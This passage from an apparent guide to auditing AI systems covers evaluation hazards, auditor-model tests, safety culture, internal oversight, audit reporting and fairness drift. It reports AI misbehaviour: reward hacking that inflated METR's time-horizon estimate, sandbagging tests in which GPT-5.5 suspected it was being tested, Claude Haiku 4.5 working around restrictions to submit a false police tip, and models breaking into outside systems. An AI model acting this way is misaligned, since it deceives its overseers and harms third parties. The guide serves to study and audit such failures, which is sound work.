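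A model's test score can depend on how many tokens, the units of text it processes, it is allowed to use. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the limit in a test of hacking skills from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising, so the result is a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success, since an attack that works once in 50 attempts may still be worthwhile at $10 an attempt, or about $500 per success.

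OpenAI names five hazards that can distort a score:

| Hazard | Usual effect on the score | What an auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking: the model gets credit through a shortcut | Too high | Read a sample of the successes |
| Contamination: the model has seen the answers or can look them up | Too high | Use new, private tasks |
| Refusals | Too low | Count them and report them separately |
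| Broken tasks, for example with a missing file | Too low | Confirm that each task can be solved |
| Sandbagging: the model underperforms on purpose | Too low | Read its reasoning, and vary what it stands to lose |

These hazards can change a conclusion. METR measures the length of task an AI agent can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task takes a human. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. After staff read the successful attempts and excluded those that came from reward hacking, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

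Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by giving it reason to think that high scores might block its deployment. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, versus none of the comparison samples. Its correct answers are therefore weaker evidence that it doesn't sandbag.

OpenAI is advising the people who examine its own models, and it asks them to include its product Codex as a baseline. But much of the advice would make OpenAI's models look more capable and its safeguards weaker, which makes the advice more credible. The guidance deliberately leaves open how to test for misalignment, a model's tendency to act against the intentions of its users or developers.

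Evaluators often use other AI models to look for such behaviour. In Petri, a leading tool, an auditor model invents a situation, a target model acts in it and judge models score what the target did. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) tested how far the scores depend on the material given to the auditor model. In some runs the auditor received a real codebase to make its scenarios more realistic, and in others it received transcripts of the target's earlier behaviour on a related benchmark. The table gives average scores, from 1 to 10, for reward hacking on impossible coding tasks. Each average covers about 20 runs.

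| Auditor model | Target model | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Grok 4.5's scores as a target ranged from 1.3 to 9.1. Without extra material, it scored 1.7 with one auditor model and 4.8 with the other. The transcripts probably mattered little, because a summary of the benchmark alone produced most of the increase. The increase disappeared when Slater and colleagues described reward hacking to the auditor in different words. They found no consistent effect on the two other behaviours they studied, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. They used only coding tasks and AI judges.

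A score of 9.1 is good evidence that someone can lead the model into cheating, but it doesn't measure how often the model cheats in ordinary work. Slater and colleagues advise trying several auditor models first. The auditor should then decide on the setup before the main test, as with a pass mark, and publish the setup with the score.

### Where the parts join

In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed and killed 346 people. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* identifies two main contributors, both failures to make the parts of a system work together. Boeing had updated the control software without adequate review, and the pilots had not been trained to counter the errors it caused.

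The review screened 4,259 documents on AI auditing that were found in late 2024, and only 58 focused on how parts connect. A connection can fail inside one system, for instance if a formatting error corrupts patient records on their way to a diagnostic model. It can fail between the system and its surroundings, for instance if doctors misread a recommendation or have no time to look at it. It can also fail between two AI systems, as with the translation tool and the triage model.

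Even these 58 documents left large gaps. Many treated a model's accuracy as the performance of the whole system. One claimed to audit AI systems that classify melanoma, but measured only the models. About 10% assessed whether the connections between parts were compatible, and 7% assessed whether anyone had clear authority over decisions at those connections. When a product included a general-purpose model, auditors usually checked either the model or the product, and the model's supplier and buyer rarely worked together to check the whole chain. Nearly three quarters of the audits were internal. Almost two thirds of the documents proposed a method without applying it, so the review is a better guide to what researchers recommend than to what auditors do.

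For the triage model, an auditor could enter invented patients at the reception desk and trace their records to the nurse's screen. One record might give a temperature in Fahrenheit. Another might have no blood pressure reading, so the auditor can check whether the software treats the blank as zero. The auditor could also disconnect the model on a test system. If the screen keeps showing the last ranking without a warning, nurses could keep using old results, a fault that testing the model alone would not reveal.

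### A trial of a whole procedure

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, tried to put process and results into one procedure for outside auditors. They call it assurance because they associate audits with punishment after the fact. It has four parts:

- a matrix showing who is responsible for what at each stage, from the first idea to monitoring
- interview questions for six groups, from leaders and developers to users and the communities affected
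- a grid that grades both the process and its results as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading
- a report template with four overall grades, the lowest of which means that the auditor did not get enough access

Kim and colleagues tried it on two real systems. They interviewed four people about a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, and seven about a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency. The interviews turned up problems with both. Leaders at the firm had wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, and the team ended up "building something that no one was asking for". At the agency, a user wanted to know how the tool affected people seeking housing but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on that tool, and some of those interviewed struggled to remember the early stages, which is a good reason to keep records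 during development.

Six experts then heard a ten-minute presentation. Most thought the framework was sound and usable, though one could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to it, and another found it too general.

This is thin evidence that the procedure works. The researchers collected no datasets, performance figures or documents from either system, so they never properly tested the half of the framework that examines results. They applied their own framework and revised it after the first case. In that case, the firm had already retired the tool. They interviewed nobody from the affected communities, and found the experts through their own contacts and referrals. Part of the funding came from a university centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services.

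Kim and colleagues describe their evidence as exploratory. They write that a proper test would be a randomised study in which organisations act on the recommendations and auditors return over several years to see whether the systems have improved.

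## Assessing safety culture and internal oversight

An auditor who has checked a year of releases knows whether the team followed its procedures that year. It is harder to predict whether the team will follow them next year if a test fails just before a customer's deadline. That depends partly on the company's safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that determine how it treats safety when safety conflicts with other goals. It also depends on whether anyone outside the team can stop the release.

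### Safety culture and safety climate

Safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency brought the term "safety culture" into use in their 1986 report on the Chernobyl disaster, where operators had disabled safety systems to complete a test. Their report *Safety Culture* (1991) defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that ensure nuclear safety gets the attention it deserves as an overriding priority.

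In September 1991, a Continental Express plane broke up over Texas, killing all 14 people on board. Mechanics had removed 47 screws from the tail, and the next shift did not know they were missing. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed maintenance and inspection staff for not following procedures. Board member John Lauber dissented because he wanted the probable cause to include management's failure to establish a culture in which people followed those procedures.

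Safety climate is narrower than safety culture and means what staff currently believe about the priority of safety where they work. It can be measured with a questionnaire. For *Safety Climate in Industrial Organizations* (1980), the psychologist Dov Zohar surveyed workers at 20 Israeli companies. A questionnaire captures only part of a culture, because people rarely report habits they no longer notice. If everyone at the triage company blames the nurses for night-time errors, the survey will not reveal a problem.

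### How well surveys predict accidents

Researchers have pooled dozens of studies that compare safety climate scores with accidents and injuries. A correlation of −1 would mean that accidents always fell in proportion to the rise in scores, and 0 would mean no such relationship. The last column of the table converts each correlation into a probability, where 50% is no better than chance. The conversion assumes that scores and accidents both follow a bell curve.

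| Meta-analysis | Climate score | Correlation with accidents and injuries | Chance that someone in the better half on climate is also in the better half on accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke (2006), *The Relationship Between Safety Climate and Safety Performance* | All studies | −0.22 | 57% |
| Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009), *Workplace Safety* | One person's view | −0.14 | 54% |
| Christian and colleagues | A work group's shared view | −0.39 | 63% (for groups) |

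A group's average is much more informative than one person's opinion, but sorting groups by their averages still puts more than a third of them in the wrong half. These correlations also include a correction for unreliable measurement, so a real survey would be slightly less accurate.

Cause and effect are hard to separate too. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) found that past injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate score better than the score predicted later injuries. A poor score may therefore partly reflect earlier accidents. Of the topics in the questionnaires, managers' commitment to safety was the most robust predictor of injuries, which is a good reason to ask about it.

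Most of this research concerns injuries to workers in factories, hospitals and similar workplaces. Falls and cuts are common enough to measure, but disasters are rare and may have different causes. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the company had taken a low rate of personal injuries as a sign of safety, although that rate did not measure the risk of an explosion. An AI company's own injury rate would be an even worse guide to safety, because people who use its systems or live near them bear most of the risks. A climate survey at such a company can suggest where to look, but an auditor shouldn't treat the score as a forecast.

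### Comparing four kinds of evidence

Each source is weak alone, so the auditor should compare several that are unlikely to fail in the same way. The order also matters, because an auditor who starts with interviews hears the company's account before knowing what to ask. At the triage company, the auditor could proceed as follows.

1. The auditor goes through two years of releases and lists every one in which a test missed its limit, a reviewer objected or somebody relaxed a limit shortly before the deadline. Managers do not choose the cases.
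2. The auditor compares the company's reports of incidents and near misses with records that somebody else keeps, such as the hospital's log of overrides.
3. The auditor, not the personnel department, runs an anonymous survey.
4. The auditor interviews engineers, team leaders, executives and recent leavers about the cases from the first two steps.
5. The auditor writes down where the four kinds of evidence disagree, and investigates those points before drafting any finding.

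The auditor should start with past release decisions because they are the closest thing to a direct observation of safety culture. Suppose reviewers objected to nine of 24 releases and the company delayed two. That ratio alone proves little, since some objections may have been mistaken. The auditor has to read all nine objections and find out who answered each one, with what evidence, and whether the answer came before the release. The auditor should also check what happened to the reviewers. If the three most persistent ones have all moved to other teams, the auditor should ask them why.

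#### Few reports can mean safety or silence

Incident records are easy to misread because a low count may reflect underreporting. *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) compared construction companies' official injury logs with medical claims from the same projects. Companies with a good safety climate had left 47% of eligible injuries out of their logs, compared with 81% for companies with a poor one. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) similarly found that better-led hospital nursing teams had higher recorded rates of drug errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to talk about them.

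A second record lets the auditor estimate how many incidents went unreported. Suppose staff at the triage company reported 20 near misses last year. The auditor independently finds 30 in the hospital's logs, only six of which staff had reported. If staff reported about a fifth of all near misses, their 20 reports imply a total of roughly 100. Because this estimate rests on only 30 cases, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to more than 200. The method also assumes that the two sources find incidents independently. Serious incidents are more likely to appear in both, which makes the estimate too low.

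#### Surveys and interviews

The response rate to a staff survey can matter as much as the answers. Suppose a company has 60 staff, 40 reply, and 34 of those agree that they could delay a release without harming their careers. The company might report 85% agreement, but the figure for all staff could be anywhere from 57%, if the other 20 all disagree, to 90%, if they all agree. People who fear for their jobs may be the least likely to reply, so the auditor should publish the range. Separate results for a safety team of five would not be anonymous, because the team's manager could guess who wrote what.

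Interviews need to cover several ranks because managers tend to view the safety climate more favourably than the people they manage, as Singer, Falwell and colleagues (2008) found in *Patient Safety Climate in US Hospitals*. Questions about particular events get more useful answers than questions about values. For example, an auditor could ask, "The stroke test failed on Tuesday and you shipped on Thursday. What happened on Wednesday?" That is hard to answer with a slogan, and the auditor can check the answer against the messages sent that day.

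| Indicator | Encouraging explanation | Worrying explanation | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few incident reports | Little goes wrong | Staff are afraid, or the form takes an hour | Compare with a record kept elsewhere |
| High survey scores | Staff trust their managers | Staff think managers can trace their answers, or don't know about the hazards | Response rate, and gaps between ranks |
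| No delayed release in two years | Tests catch problems early | The deadline always wins | Read the objections and waivers |
| Incidents closed within days | Staff fix causes quickly | Staff close the ticket and leave the cause | Look for the same incident again |
| Nobody uses the whistleblowing line | Staff raise concerns with their managers | Nobody trusts it | Submit a test report and follow it |
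| Every employee has completed safety training | Staff know what to do | Staff clicked through the slides | Ask a few to show how they would report a near miss |

The auditor should not average this evidence into a single culture score. Favourable survey results do not offset four ignored objections, and the board learns more from seeing the contradiction than from an average. As with fairness, the findings need narrow criteria, such as requiring somebody outside the product team to answer every objection in writing before the release. The auditor can then report that the company met this criterion in five of nine cases without having to judge its character.

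### Internal oversight

A good culture can fade when a few people leave, so companies also need formal checks on the people who make decisions. The usual arrangement, common in banking, has three "lines". At the triage company, the product team would be responsible for keeping missed heart attacks below the limit set by a separate risk team. The risk team would also monitor the results and challenge the product team. Internal audit would check whether both teams were doing their jobs.

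Jonas Schuett argues in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024) that the companies with the most capable models also need the third line, internal audit. Internal auditors report to the board, so directors do not have to rely on executives for information about risk. The auditors could also take reports from whistleblowers. Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on how well the auditors can spot bad practice.

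The capture problem is serious, and banking gives some reason to doubt that the three lines solve it. After the financial crisis, the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards (2013) concluded that the model had created "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Banks had blurred who was responsible for what, and risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people making money. An organisation chart is therefore poor evidence of oversight. An outside auditor can learn more from a few specific checks:

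- who appoints, pays and can dismiss the head of internal audit
- whether the board committee receives the internal auditors' reports before executives can edit them
- whether the committee meets the auditors without executives in the room
- how many serious findings are overdue, and who agreed to the extensions
- whether the committee has ever changed or stopped a decision

Gomez and colleagues set out four choices that frontier developers must make about internal audit: what it covers, whether to use their own staff or an outside firm, how often to audit, and what sensitive information auditors may see. These choices affect one another. For example, a company may be reluctant to show an outside firm its unreleased models. Yearly audits suit a bank, but at an AI developer they could miss several generations of a model. A mixed team, in which employees with full access work alongside outside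 specialists, seems most practical, provided the board rather than the research director hires the specialists.

Staff also need a way to report safety concerns without going through their managers. American aviation has had a confidential reporting system since 1976, when NASA began running one for the aviation regulator. NASA removes names from the reports, and people who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty for it. Because a separate agency runs the system, pilots can use it without having to trust the regulator, which could take away their licences.

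California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to give staff who work on severe risks an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. The company must update the person who reported a concern every month and share the reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly. An auditor can use dated records to check whether the company has met both duties. The law also protects these staff when they report certain dangers to public authorities or to people inside the company with the power to investigate. It does not list outside evaluators among the recipients of protected reports.

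### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not specify what the researchers had done. OpenAI had given much the same reason when it first confirmed the departures, CBS News reported in *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

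The researchers dispute this. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He said the company told him it fired him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave him no further details. He also said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on ensuring that AI models can still be monitored. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety before its near-term corporate interests.

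In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three of the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time. They denied being the source of a leak to the press. They praised the culture they had known, in which staff could raise concerns and disagree openly, but worried that the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure where the limits were.

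An auditor could not tell from these statements why OpenAI dismissed them. The explanations are compatible, because a company can discover a real breach and punish it more harshly when the person has been a nuisance. The best test would be to compare similar cases. Evidence that other employees had shared equally sensitive material, for instance with a supplier, and kept their jobs would weaken OpenAI's account, while evidence that the company had dismissed people in sales for the same thing would support it. The auditor would also need the investigation file, the policy in force when the messages were sent, and any instructions Korbak had received about METR. METR should have its own copies of what he sent, which the auditor could compare with OpenAI's.

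Some criteria don't depend on the motive, such as whether staff who work with an outside evaluator have written rules on what they may share. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but the researchers describe the rules as unclear. An auditor could give ten current employees the same five invented requests from an evaluator and ask which they would answer. If their answers differed widely, the rules would not be clear enough in practice, whatever the investigation had found.

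Even if the dismissals were justified, they could have made colleagues afraid to speak. The auditor could check for this by comparing survey results and the number of concerns raised before and after the dismissals. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company responded with an internal memo as well as a public statement. The memo would show what staff were told about where the limits are. The fears of three former employees are a good reason to investigate, but they don't show how several thousand others feel. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive to protect whistleblowers, but their letter doesn't establish how staff feel or what happened.

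Finally, the auditor should ask the three oversight bodies what they knew about the dismissals and when. A safety committee that first learned of the dismissals from the news could not have checked them for retaliation before they happened. If the committee did review the evidence beforehand, its minutes should record that.

### Anthropic and the false police tip

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip through a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, claiming to recall someone near the scene who matched the description. According to the police statement in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered this on September 28 and notified the police on October 7. The tip went to spam and never reached an investigator. The police called the two-month delay in detection and reporting "unacceptable"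 and said the company must strengthen its safeguards.

Anthropic says the model was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Its instructions banned logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal data and sending anything destructive, but they did not ban forms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this kind of case with several others and judges that those found so far had minimal real-world impact. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) adds that the company is changing its training and attributes most of the behaviours to "persistence", in which the model works around a restriction instead of stopping.

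An auditor could conclude from the dates that most of the delay came from monitoring, since it took 72 days to detect the tip and another nine to tell the police. Anthropic may have been slow during those nine days, or it may have needed them to look for related cases, since it also notified other agencies and briefed the White House. The auditor could find out which from messages sent during that period. The auditor could also record a weakness in the design of the safeguard. A list of forbidden actions fails whenever its writers forget one, and a model visiting random websites will encounter many forms. A short list of permitted actions would have been safer.

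It is harder to say whether the slow detection reflects a low priority for safety or just a difficult search. Anthropic's earlier searches show how much an incident count depends on where the company looks. In July it disclosed three cases, found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, in which its models had broken into outside organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January. Staff noticed the omission in August while assembling material for METR. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for review by Claude, and the company found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

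That search was complete by September 9, almost three weeks before Anthropic found the false tip. The auditor should ask whether the July 18 transcript was among the 481 million. If it wasn't, the company needs a better inventory of where its models run. If it was, either the scan missed it or a reviewer saw it and thought it too minor to pursue. A reviewer dismissing a false statement to murder investigators would be a much stronger sign of a cultural problem than a gap in the search.

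Anthropic's decision to publish is some evidence that it reports embarrassing events, though outsiders can't see what it left out. Published counts are also a poor way to rank companies. OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September, according to Fortune, but a company that never searched its logs could disclose none.

### Rehearsed answers

Staff can rehearse their answers, which leads some people to argue that nobody can audit culture. Companies do prepare, as AstraZeneca's managers did, and employees who own shares in an AI company also have a financial reason to praise it. These problems would undermine an audit that consisted only of a survey and a day of scheduled interviews.

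Rehearsal is much less effective against the other evidence. Staff cannot rehearse a decision they made 18 months ago, or alter the log on a hospital's computer. Coached staff also tend to give similar answers and to have none when the auditor asks what happened next. If six people describe the same delayed release in the same words but disagree on who delayed it, the auditor has some evidence that they were coached.

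Sincere answers may be a bigger problem than lies. A team that has talked itself out of its doubts will honestly report that it takes safety seriously, and interview techniques for detecting lies won't help. This is another reason to begin with the records of decisions. Those records may be incomplete, because people who expect an audit can have awkward conversations by phone instead. The auditor can report that the explanation for a decision is missing, but can't reconstruct what was said.

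Employees are sometimes franker than the objection assumes. Shortly before the explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery, consultants surveyed and interviewed the refinery's workers about safety. Many said they feared dying at work, and the consultants told management in writing that they had never seen a site where that fear was so widespread.

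## Reporting findings and getting them acted on

The consultants at Texas City warned managers in writing, but the refinery still exploded. A written finding protects people only if someone with authority acts on it. An audit report also has to let readers judge how far they can rely on it.

### What the report should contain

*Audit Cards* (2025), a paper on how evaluators report their work, names the lack of reporting standards as a barrier to transparency. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues propose a standard report that covers scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The table adds criteria, access, severity and expiry conditions to that list, and its entries for the triage model are invented.

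| Part | Entry for the triage model |
|---|---|
| Scope | Version 4.2 in one emergency department, June to October; no children, because the hospital had too few cases |
| Criteria | The hospital's 14 requirements, fixed on May 20 and attached in full |
| Access | Given: release records, test outputs, hospital logs, 11 interviews. Refused: complaints from other hospitals |
| Assurance | Limited, because the auditor worked from samples and relied on the company's account of its training data |
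| Conclusion | The product met 11 requirements and failed two; the evidence on one was too weak to decide |
| Findings | One critical, one major, each with its evidence |
| Conditions | Valid for version 4.2 with the settings recorded on October 1 |

An audit report needs to record what the company refused to share as well as what the auditor examined. Otherwise, readers can't tell that the company withheld its complaints file, for example. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to give the reason for each gap, since a shortage of money, an irrelevant topic and a refusal have very different implications. Financial auditors who can't get enough evidence qualify their opinion or decline to give one, and AI auditors need the same options.

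As OpenAI advises, the report should also name the claim each test was designed to support. It should explain its reasoning in enough detail that a second auditor with the unredacted report and the same access could repeat the main steps.

A finding's severity rating should depend on the worst plausible harm and on whether anything else would catch the error, not on how hard the problem is to fix. In a hospital, "critical" might mean that a patient could die and no other safeguard would prevent it. The number of findings is a poor measure of safety by itself, because a product with nine minor faults may well be safer than one with a single critical fault.

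### A model finding

This is how the auditor might write up the major finding.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The screen warns nurses within one minute if the model stops responding |
| Finding | Not met: the screen keeps showing the last ranking, with no warning |
| Evidence | On October 6 the auditor cut the connection five times on a test system and saw no warning within 20 minutes. Hospital logs show three lost connections since June, the longest lasting 47 minutes |
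| Severity | Major: new patients are missing from the ranking, though nurses can still see them in the waiting room |
| Cause | The specification covered error messages but not silence, so no release test included a lost connection |
| Corrective action | Clear the ranking and show a warning after one minute; add a lost connection to the tests for every release |
| Owner | The company's head of engineering, by name |
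| Due date | November 13 |
| Closed when | The auditor has repeated the test on the version in use and found the new test in the records of the next release |

The new warning would fix this fault, and the extra release test would address the reason it reached the ward. If the auditor had written "human error" under cause, the company could have sent an engineer on a course and left the specification unchanged. Nurses also need protection before November 13, so the hospital could ask the shift leader to check the connection every half hour until then.

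The company, not the auditor, should propose the corrective action, and the auditor should judge whether it addresses the cause. If the company decides to leave a problem unfixed, a named person should accept the risk in writing. For this product, someone at the hospital should sign too, because the patients are the hospital's.

A repair is unproven until an independent party tests it. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The public therefore had only OpenAI's assurance that this configuration worked.

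### Full reports and public summaries

Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and relevant executives, and in some cases to regulators. Other employees and government bodies could get a lightly redacted version. The company could also publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. The summary should give at least the audit's scope, assurance level and conclusions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Illinois will require large frontier developers to publish summaries of their audits from January 2028.

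Some details should stay out of the public version. UK AISI summarises a Canadian proposal for "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain their purpose and methods but withhold material such as datasets on biological weapons or successful ways around a safeguard. Publishing these could help attackers or spoil the tests. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends that companies give the detailed methods and results to government bodies when security concerns prevent full publication, so that someone outside the company can still check them.

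Readers also need to know what kind of material is missing. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, staff member Lucas Sato listed the redactions: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Sato said none of them affected the conclusions or tone. Readers had to trust METR on that, but they could at least see that the redactions did not concern, for instance, a failed test. Sato thought it was reasonable for OpenAI to review a public report that METR did not intend as formal oversight. A formal audit needs tighter limits on what the company may change.

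When an auditor finds a flaw in a general-purpose model, it is easy to forget the companies further down the supply chain. The triage company, for example, may have built the flaw into its product without knowing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that evaluators badly need infrastructure for passing such findings to everyone affected. Until that exists, a buyer can require its supplier by contract to pass on adverse findings about the underlying model.

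### Letting the company correct facts

Auditors make mistakes, and the company is often best placed to spot them. Brundage and colleagues want the company to have set opportunities to correct errors in a draft, supply evidence the auditor missed and respond to preliminary conclusions. The auditor should record these responses and, where appropriate, include them in the final report with an explanation of how it handled them. An arbitrator can settle any remaining disputes while the rest of the audit continues.

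The hospital's auditor can reasonably require evidence for any correction. If the company shows that one of the three lost connections was planned maintenance, the auditor changes the number. If the company asks for "not met" to become "partly met" because the wording will upset customers, the auditor keeps the finding and prints the objection beside it. A fixed period for comments, perhaps two weeks, stops the company from delaying a bad report until after its next sale.

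Developers had promised little of this by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the policies of leading companies and gave every one 0% for a commitment not to interfere with evaluators' findings. A low score means that the company had made no such written promise, not that it had interfered. In September 2026 more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control. The letter also asks companies to let evaluators report disagreements with one another or with company staff. Reporting these would help a board, because a single agreed text can hide the report's most doubtful judgement.

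### How often developers respond in public

In November 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, in which Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence that developers and governments act on outside evaluations. They collected reports issued by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, and sorted the findings as follows.

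| Group of findings | Number | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,120 | Distinct findings about frontier models, from 449 reports |
| Adverse and trackable | 211 | Empirical findings about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks |
| Significant risk | 179 | Findings that met risk criteria the researchers had set in advance |
| Significant risk, without a documented company response | 154 of 179 (86%) | The company had published no specific and proportionate response |
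| Adverse and trackable, with a documented policy response | 40 of 211 (19%) | Policymakers had taken up the finding; only one case involved binding action |

A company's response counted only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and attribute it explicitly to the finding. Judging hazards by developers' own frameworks was sensible because it makes the findings harder for a company to dismiss as trivial.

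The researchers could not count repairs that companies kept quiet about, which is the study's main limitation. If an evaluator published a way around a model's refusals and the developer retrained the model to fix it without mentioning the report, the study would record no response. Developers may stay quiet because describing the repair might help people attack older versions, and because crediting the evaluator means admitting a fault. They had also had less than four months to respond to the newest findings. The share of findings that developers truly ignored could therefore be much lower than 86%. The 25 findings with a documented response were not necessarily fixed either, because a published mitigation may not work.

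Repeating the original tests on the developers' current models would show how many of the 154 problems remain, though not why the others went away. The Belfer Center study does establish that outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer responded. A company could provide much of this information without revealing any secrets. For example, it could state publicly that it has dealt with finding 7, and the evaluator could confirm this after a retest without describing the repair.

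#### Evaluation findings and audit findings

Most of these reports were evaluations rather than formal audits, so the 86% isn't an estimate of how often companies ignore auditors. An evaluator can publish a worrying result without agreed criteria, and the company doesn't have to reply. METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it should not be considered to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. It did its early work under confidentiality agreements that gave it no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and there was no formal expectation that the results would affect a release. METR also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

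METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* still describes its evaluations partly as pilots of arrangements between developers and outside evaluators. Of the 15 evaluation reports it lists, three, all on Chinese models, had no company involvement. The other 12 involved a partnership with a developer, though a developer that agrees to a partnership has not necessarily agreed to fix any problems found.

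The contract for a formal audit can require a written reply to every finding, and the auditor can return to check the repairs. This should lead to action on more findings, but the study did not test it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. The Belfer Center researchers compared evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up.

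For the triage model, those mechanisms can be simple. The hospital's board could receive a monthly list of open findings, the most severe first, showing how long each has been open and who agreed to any extension. A critical finding past its due date would go on the agenda of the board's next meeting, and the contract could let the hospital withhold payment until the auditor closes the finding.

### When results expire

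An audit can also lose its value when the system changes. Brundage and colleagues want a conclusion flagged or downgraded once the conditions stated in the report no longer hold. They propose a full review once or twice a year for things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture. Releases, training runs and incidents would trigger their own reviews, and automated monitoring would cover the live system's behaviour and settings.

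This is hardest when the audited organisation uses another company's model over the internet, because the provider can change or withdraw it. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) examined how long a fairness audit of such a model stays accurate. The models received a pitch for a start-up and a profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. Within each study, the pitches stayed the same and the founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Gender and origin were signalled mainly by the founder's name. Half the founders had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the other half had attended a less prestigious university in the US, the UK or China.

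Each model answered each of the 216 combinations 25 times per pitch, or 5,400 calls. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls in total. The most consistent effect was a premium for founders from elite universities. Facchini uses this premium only to find out how long a measurement stays valid, and does not claim that the premium is unfair.

#### The same name a year later

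Only one of the four models from 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available in the same way a year later. Facchini sent it the same prompts under the same dated name and found that the elite premium had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and that a premium of 0.30 for French names over white American ones had disappeared. Five weeks later the elite premium was 0.38, which suggests that the change over the year was larger than ordinary variation.

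Taken together, the nine effects Facchini measured had changed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005). But the audit used only 36 names, and no single effect passed a stricter test that allowed for differences between names and for testing nine effects at once. The 2025 records also don't show which model answered. OpenAI may have replaced the model or changed how it ran it, and the outputs aren't enough to tell which.

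#### Successor models

The second study compared the four 2025 models with their successors. All four pairs differed in their overall pattern of effects. Under DeepSeek's old model, elite founders were 7 percentage points more likely than the others to receive money. Under its successor, the gap was 33 points. Among founders who received money, however, the elite advantage shrank from about €30,400 to €9,400, so an auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported that the bias had fallen by two thirds.

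Only the OpenAI pair was tested on the same day, so differences in the other three comparisons could reflect the year between tests as well as the change of model. Even so, the elite premium was positive in all 16 runs across five providers. In the third study, six models each judged six different pitches, and the premium was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations. All three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The direction of the bias was therefore much more consistent than its size, which ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 standard deviations across the 16 runs.

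#### How much warning providers give

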